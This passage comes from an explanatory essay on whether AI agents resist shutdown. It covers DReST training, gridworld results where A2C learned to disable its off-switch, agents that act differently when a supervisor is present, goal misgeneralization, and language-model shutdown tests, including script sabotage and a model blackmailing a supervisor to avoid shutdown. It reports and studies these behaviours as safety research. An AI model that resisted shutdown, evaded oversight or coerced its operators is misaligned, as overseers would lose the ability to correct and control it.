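| PPO, new boards | Ordinary | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new boards | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new boards | Ordinary | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new boards | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On the single board, a neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to pressing the delay button about 97% of the time. On the new boards, the networks trained with the ordinary reward chose one length almost every time. Those trained with DReST split their choices less evenly than the DReST agents on the single board. Their average neutrality of 0.75 matches that of an agent that chooses one length 79% of the time and the other 21%, although averaging over 200 boards can hide large differences between boards.

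Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST networks were more useful than the ordinary networks on new boards. The ordinary networks did better on the training boards, so they had apparently learned more that was specific to those boards. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped keep the DReST networks from doing the same. This is plausible, since other kinds of randomness in training have that effect, but they do not test the explanation separately.

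DReST also tolerates errors in m. Thornley and colleagues removed the division by m and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so agents still chose each length at least 11% of the time. Designers would need only a rough estimate of m, which is how much an agent could achieve in the time it has.

The method also works with algorithms that lack Q-learning's guarantee of safe interruptibility, including A2C, which learned to disable the off-switch in 2017. Thornley and colleagues add that safe interruptibility only ensures that training never rewards an agent for avoiding shutdown, and that the agent could still generalise badly and avoid shutdown later.

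### From random choices to accepting shutdown

A neutral agent in these experiments still presses the delay button about half the time. Thornley and colleagues do not aim for an agent that never presses it, because that agent would prefer shorter episodes. A more capable agent with that preference might try to bring about its own shutdown, for example by behaving badly on purpose.

They expect the randomness to matter less outside the gridworlds, where actions usually change the chance of shutdown instead of fixing when it happens. They compare the agent to a person who freely chooses to settle a decision by tossing a coin. It would be strange for that person to then pay someone to bias the coin. An agent that chooses between episode lengths at random likewise should not give up anything it values to make one length more likely, so it will not resist shutdown if resisting always means giving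 up something it values.

This step needs further assumptions about the agent, and Thornley and colleagues call their argument for those assumptions somewhat speculative. A network might learn to randomise only on boards with a visible delay button. The obvious test is to put agents trained in this way on boards where a button changes only the probability of shutdown, but both papers leave it for later work. The only direct test of shutdown resistance in Cullen and colleagues' paper uses a language model. The experiments show that agents that output only moves can be trained to choose randomly between episode lengths, but they do not yet show that such agents leave an off-switch alone.

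### The cost in performance

Thorstad objects that a neutral agent gives up rewards it could easily get. In the main gridworld, always playing the long game earns 3 points, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 2.5. Both count as fully useful because the usefulness measure compares each game only with others of the same length.

Thorstad compares the agent to a person who reasons that they will be better off having kept the money whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each length of game but ignores that it can choose a longer and better game.

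The loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the coin values the board's designer chooses. If the coin in the long game were worth 300, a neutral agent would average 151. But the loss is limited as a share of the best possible reward. With two lengths, an agent that plays each perfectly and chooses them equally often gets at least half of that reward. With ten lengths, it might get only a tenth.

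Cullen and colleagues accept that the total value of the coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They reject it as a measure because an agent that maximised it would always choose the longer game, which is the preference they want to remove. They also rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. When shutdown is a matter of chance, such an agent should behave much like one that is certain it cannot affect when it will be shut down, and get on with its work in whatever time it has. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this too.

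How serious the loss is depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If an operator has set a time limit for good reasons, the agent should not be pursuing the extra coins. If the operator would gladly let a robot spend another hour on a useful job, a neutral robot loses that hour of work unless the operator extends the time. A fully neutral robot also has no reason to spend time recharging if a flat battery counts as the end of the episode. Designers would have to treat running out of power differently from shutdown, or have a separate system handle recharging.

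Thorstad thinks the drawback is acceptable only if there is good reason to expect dangerous resistance to shutdown. The corridor experiment gives a reason to expect a simple agent with the wrong incentives to resist shutdown, but no reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Other tests from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests an agent that can refuse to shut down. A network with two hidden layers of 512 units chooses both a direction to move and whether to accept shutdown. The board has two shutdown tiles, each with its own button that disables it. The agent can ignore one tile by refusing, but it can avoid the other's effect only by staying off it or disabling it. Unlike the 2017 corridor, this experiment separates refusing a request from tampering with the mechanism.

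In the version with a large reward for shutting down, the agent reached its goal in about 86% of runs and accepted shutdown in about 9% when neither tile was disabled at the start. When both tiles were disabled at the start, it reached the goal in 98%. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether an agent refuses shutdown or never reaches the tile. Cullen and colleagues describe a related proposal by Hudson to train agents to act as if they could refuse shutdown without penalty, but to accept it when a request comes. Such an agent should have no reason to put effort into preventing requests.

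In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the agent, called the child, can switch off its supervisor, called the mother. After that, nothing interrupts the child's reward. The paper derives a break-even point much like the one for the corridor. In its training world, the child does better by switching the mother off if the reward for caring for her is less than about 82% of the child's own reward.

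*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* reports a simulation in which all five runs of each training arm labelled STOP produced a child that frequently switched the mother off. In the arms that used correction instead, the probability that the child did so rounded to zero. The paper concludes that the care it builds into the child does not protect the supervisor, because the reward for care would have to grow along with the child's own reward. An operator who raises a robot's reward for its task without changing its supervision could therefore give it a reason to remove that supervision.

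### Measuring POWER on a grid

Gridworlds are also small enough for researchers to calculate Turner and colleagues' POWER directly. POWERplay, the software toolkit on Clark's list of results, measures power-seeking incentives in reinforcement-learning environments, including some with several agents. Harris at Gladstone AI released it in 2022.

A board of three cells by three gives an idea of what such a measurement contains. Suppose a robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring cell, and each cell's reward is an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1. Leaving out the option of switching off, the POWER of each position is:

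| Position | γ close to 0 | γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3/4 | 9/10 |
| Middle of an edge | 4/5 | 9/10 |
| Centre | 5/6 | 9/10 |
| Off | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When the discount rate γ is close to 0, only the next step counts, so POWER depends on how many cells the robot can occupy next. When γ is close to 1, the robot has time to reach the best cell from anywhere, so the differences between positions disappear. Being off is still worse than being on at every discount rate.

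Researchers can calculate these numbers from the board and the chosen distribution of rewards without training an agent, and the numbers do not show where a trained agent would go. Clark treats such measurements as evidence that power-seeking is real at the scale of a gridworld. They show an incentive averaged over many goals, whereas A2C's route to the button shows behaviour under one goal. Designers could use POWER measurements to find the places on a board where a switch matters most, but they would still need to train agents there to see how they behave.

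### What a designed board can test

Leike and colleagues describe their gridworlds as minimal safety checks. An algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple gridworld is unlikely to behave safely in a more complex environment. Passing gives much weaker evidence about how it will behave there, and they warn that a set of tests can't prove that an algorithm has no problems.

Another of their experiments suggests that success on one board may not carry over to another. They trained both algorithms to cross a bridge over lava and then moved the bridge by one cell. Average scores on the changed board fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C, and some agents walked straight into the lava. Rainbow's indifference to the button might also disappear if the button or the corridor moved. Cullen and colleagues' new boards are a better test of this, although each has a delay button that the agent can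 reach.

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is watching. In a gridworld where taking a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Neither algorithm needed language or any idea of deception to learn this, because the board showed whether the supervisor was there and the reward depended on it.

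Designers also put the important actions where an agent will easily find them. In the corridor environment, the button is three cells from the start, so an agent moving at random will soon step on it. DQN, by contrast, never picked up the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The gridworlds therefore provide good evidence that an agent will disable its switch once it has learned in training that doing so increases its reward, but almost no evidence about how often a robot in a real building would discover a way to do it.

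A designed board is better suited to checking a precise prediction. Leike and colleagues reported results only for a 50% chance of interruption, far above the break-even point. That chance is a setting in their code, so researchers could lower it and see whether A2C stops pressing the button at around 3% to 5%, as the calculation predicts. If A2C still pressed the button at 1%, where the detour loses more reward than it saves, its reward would no longer explain its behaviour.

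## Whether the lack of language makes an agent safer

None of the power-seeking theorems involves language, so they apply to any agent that meets their conditions, whether or not it uses language. But language may affect which agents meet those conditions, so the theorems do not show that game players and robot controllers are as likely to resist shutdown as chatbots are. Language may also give an agent reasons to accept shutdown that the theorems leave out.

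### How a lack of language can protect

Language models in shutdown tests learn about the off-switch by reading about it. In the maths experiment in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), a message tells the model what will trigger the shutdown. *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, by Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar test. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes tried to rename the shutdown script or remove the computer's permission to run it, and a model can learn both methods from text about computers.

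An action-output agent has to find such a trick by trial and error, or by planning with a model of its surroundings that includes the switch. In the corridor gridworld, an agent that moves at random has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching the button in its first three moves. If disabling a switch took a specific sequence of 15 moves, with four options at each step, an agent moving at random would succeed about once in a billion tries.

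The agent may also have no representation of the switch. Training encourages a network to represent only what helps it earn reward. If a robot's training simulation contained no switch, seeing a real emergency button may not change its behaviour. Even an agent that can recognise the button may have no action that affects it.

An agent without language also has fewer ways to influence the people who control the switch. Thorstad describes a test in which Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, a threat that a robot arm has no way to make.

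These protections come from limited knowledge and limited reach, which often accompany a lack of language but need not. A planner with a detailed simulation of a building, including its fuse box, could work out how to keep the power on without using language. An agent can also avoid shutdown without representing the switch, like the robot that preferred the room where its operator could not reach the switch. The tailgating car in El Mhamdi and colleagues' example even influences a person, by making the driver in front afraid to brake.

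### Replies that rely on understanding

Several of Thorstad's replies to arguments about dangerous agents rely on abilities that language models have and most robot controllers lack. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it because the point of a cure is to save lives and end suffering. GPT-4o also explained why an agent should not hoard keys in a game that rewards opening chests. Thorstad concludes that systems with this much understanding are far less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

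A language model's statements about a plan are only indirect evidence of what it would do. An action-output agent doesn't provide even that evidence, because nobody can ask it about a plan. Thorstad describes a system that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one and was rewarded according to the red brick's height. It learned to turn the red brick instead, because it had only the reward to learn from and the reward did not express what the designers wanted.

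Thorstad's reply that a shutdown request is evidence of danger still partly holds. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that has picked up something unpleasant on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once its owner says to. Thornley's theorem covers only the preferences an agent has before any request, and a request can change them.

The dog only needs to recognise a command, not understand a sentence. A robot could respond to a red lamp in the same way if its training had given the lamp a meaning. Suppose a robot puts the chance that carrying on will cause a disaster at 0.1%. It values a disaster at −1,000, a normal run at 10 and being off at 0, so carrying on is worth about 9. Then a red lamp lights, which the robot has learned is 50 times as likely before a disaster as before a normal run. Its estimate of the chance of disaster rises to about 4.8%. Carrying on is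 now worth about −38, so the robot prefers to be off.

This works only if the robot has learned what the lamp means and counts the disaster as a loss. A controller trained on a fixed reward for moving boxes may do neither. The lamp also has only the meanings its designers gave it in advance, whereas an operator can tell a language model about a danger that nobody foresaw. That matters because Thorstad expects agents to be more willing to accept urgent requests that come with good reasons.

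The absence of language has less effect on the objections to counting goals, including the Dreamland Problem, because they do not assume it. But Thorstad adds that even an imperfect capacity for moral learning would be enough for a superintelligent agent to see that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. There is no reason to expect the same of a controller that has learned only from a task reward.

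Thorstad's snake example also assumes that an agent picks up the relevant features of its past experience and applies them in new situations. Researchers have tested whether agents without language do this.

### Coins, cheese and keys

An agent can keep its skills in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues first demonstrated this failure experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and they call it *goal misgeneralization*. Their agents were neural networks that received the screen of a simple video game and output moves. The agents generally trained on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps.

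In the game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes pick it up by accident. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a simple program that switched at random between three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

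Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the agent had learned to aim for. They trained it using two networks, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. In a test with 950 images, the critic gave much higher values to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the critic's estimates were a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

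In another experiment, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Either choice would have been consistent with its training, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

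None of these games contained an off-switch, so they do not show whether the agents would have avoided one, but they do suggest how an agent could misread a shutdown signal. Suppose the red lamp was always above the loading door during a robot's training. The robot might learn to stop at the door, and then carry on working when the operators hang the lamp somewhere else. It would be ignoring their request even though it had no desire to stay on.

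### How varied the training has to be

More varied training can correct the problem. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues replicated the original failure, then trained an agent with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level and found that it could find coins anywhere.

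The amount of variety needed in training depends on the game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tested agents in three maze games on 15-by-15 grids, in which a mouse looks for cheese or for keys and chests. It varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal required different behaviour. With standard training, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until this share reached about 10%, while about 1% was enough in the third.

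Rare levels have little effect on training because they contribute little to the average score. If the best possible score in each level is 1 and the two goals call for different behavior in only 1% of levels, an agent that fails completely in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may stop improving the agent before it removes a loss that small.

The paper's regret-based method trains more often on the levels in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels separated the goals. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, was robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. Designers usually have to estimate that score. In the keys-and-chests game, one version that relied on estimates did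 worse than standard training. The agent seldom scored well by chance in the levels that separated the goals, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

Designers could train for shutdown in the same way, by varying the lamp's position, the lighting and the robot's task, and by training most on the cases where the robot fails to stop. Thorstad agrees with proposals to give agents ample experience of shutdown requests during training. But designers would still have to reward the right behaviour in those cases, and a simulator covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

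*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* mentions research on using written task descriptions to steer agents towards the intended goal, and on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert. An agent that does not use language cannot follow a written description, but it could stop in an unfamiliar situation and signal for help, for example by lighting a lamp.

### Shutdown tests on language models

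Language models have resisted shutdown in tests, which might suggest that other agents will too. In more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were less likely to obey this instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

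The wording of the instruction also affected how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown. Thorstad reports that telling it to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its task reduced the rate only from 72% to 67%. Telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced the rate to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the models resisted because their instructions were ambiguous, since the user had asked them both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. In their version of the test, the model complied by asking for the next task, which triggered the shutdown. They ran 1,000 trials of each condition on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

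| What the user asked | Trials in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, but comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| The same, with shutdown taking priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down | 100% |

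Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted everything except compliance as a failure, including submitting answers early or saving work, so the 7% in the top row does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of trials. Schlatter and colleagues counted resistance only if the model managed to answer further questions. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the other team's clarified instructions in their own test, those instructions worked less well than theirs, so some of the disagreement comes from the exact wording.

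Gemini's written reasoning supports their explanation. When the model failed to comply without advance warning, its reasoning included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of trials. With a warning, failures were much rarer, and 89% of them included this doubt. Researchers cannot read the reasoning of an agent that outputs only actions, so they have to infer its aim from tests such as the passable wall in CoinRun.

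In the comments on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one reader objected that ambiguity does not explain the behaviour away, because the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task even without a separate desire to survive. The reply was that a goal that comes from instructions is much less worrying than one the model carries between situations, because an operator can add an instruction that takes priority. Schlatter and colleagues also name incomplete tasks as the cause in their title, so the two teams differ more over how easily instructions can remove the behaviour than over why it occurs.

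Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer much about catastrophic risk from the original experiment. It involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. The evidence is even weaker for agents that output only actions, because both the conflict and its solution were in the text of the instructions. A robot controller that does not use language cannot misunderstand a sentence about priorities. But if it earns reward for finishing a job and shutdown prevents this, the operator cannot fix the conflict by adding such a sentence, so the designers have to change the reward, the training or the switch. The tests therefore give little reason to expect such a controller to resist shutdown, and the 100% compliance rates give no reason to expect it to comply.

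### Where proposed rules draw the line

If agents without language were reliably easier to switch off, lawmakers could exempt them from rules meant to prevent a loss of control. Two sets of rules from 2025 have exemptions that would cover many such agents, but neither exempts them simply for lacking language.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) of computation, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Because these limits depend on the size of the training run, they would apply to a robot controller as well as a chatbot.

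The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to allow safe, narrow models, and would explicitly exempt application-specific uses such as self-driving cars. The restrictions could later extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

The European Union's AI Act places certain obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A controller that outputs only motor commands does not meet this test, however much computation its training used.

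The Commission uses output as a sign of how general a model is. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, it chose language because models that generate language can typically do a wider range of tasks well. The law firm Freshfields notes that a model limited to transcribing speech does not count as general-purpose, even though its output is text. It adds that a model that fails the output test can still count if it is general enough. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives weather modelling as another example likely to fall outside the rules. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Act has separate rules for some AI systems based on their use.

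Under the EU AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess systemic risks, which the European Commission says include loss of control over the model. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of a controller outside the general-purpose category has no such obligation, even if the controller can move out of its operator's reach.

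Neither the Commission's FAQ nor the main text of Scher and colleagues' proposal uses the power-seeking theorems or the interruptibility results to justify its cutoff. For shutdown avoidance, those results give no reason to base the cutoff on language output, which can matter only as a sign of something else, such as generality. An output test can also miss whether an agent understands a request to shut down, which matters in Thorstad's replies. A robot that follows written instructions but outputs only motor commands may understand such a request, yet the test would treat it like a robot that understands no language.

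The theorems are more useful for judging exemptions based on use, because their conditions concern what an agent's actions can affect. A weather model and a self-driving car are both application-specific. A forecast normally doesn't affect whether someone switches off the computer that produced it, but a car chooses where it goes and can make itself harder to stop. This is a reason to make shutdown rules stricter for the car, for example by requiring a cut-off that works whatever the car's controller does.

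Limits on training computation fit Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that more capable training produces stronger tendencies to seek power. But computation does not appear in any of the theorems, so they cannot help a government choose between a limit of 10²³ FLOP and one of 10²⁴. The theorems also leave out how much harm an agent could do. A toy robot and a forklift could have the same states, actions and possible rewards in a model, and the same share of goals would favour staying on. A regulator deciding which machine needs a certified emergency stop would have to know what each can do to the people around it.
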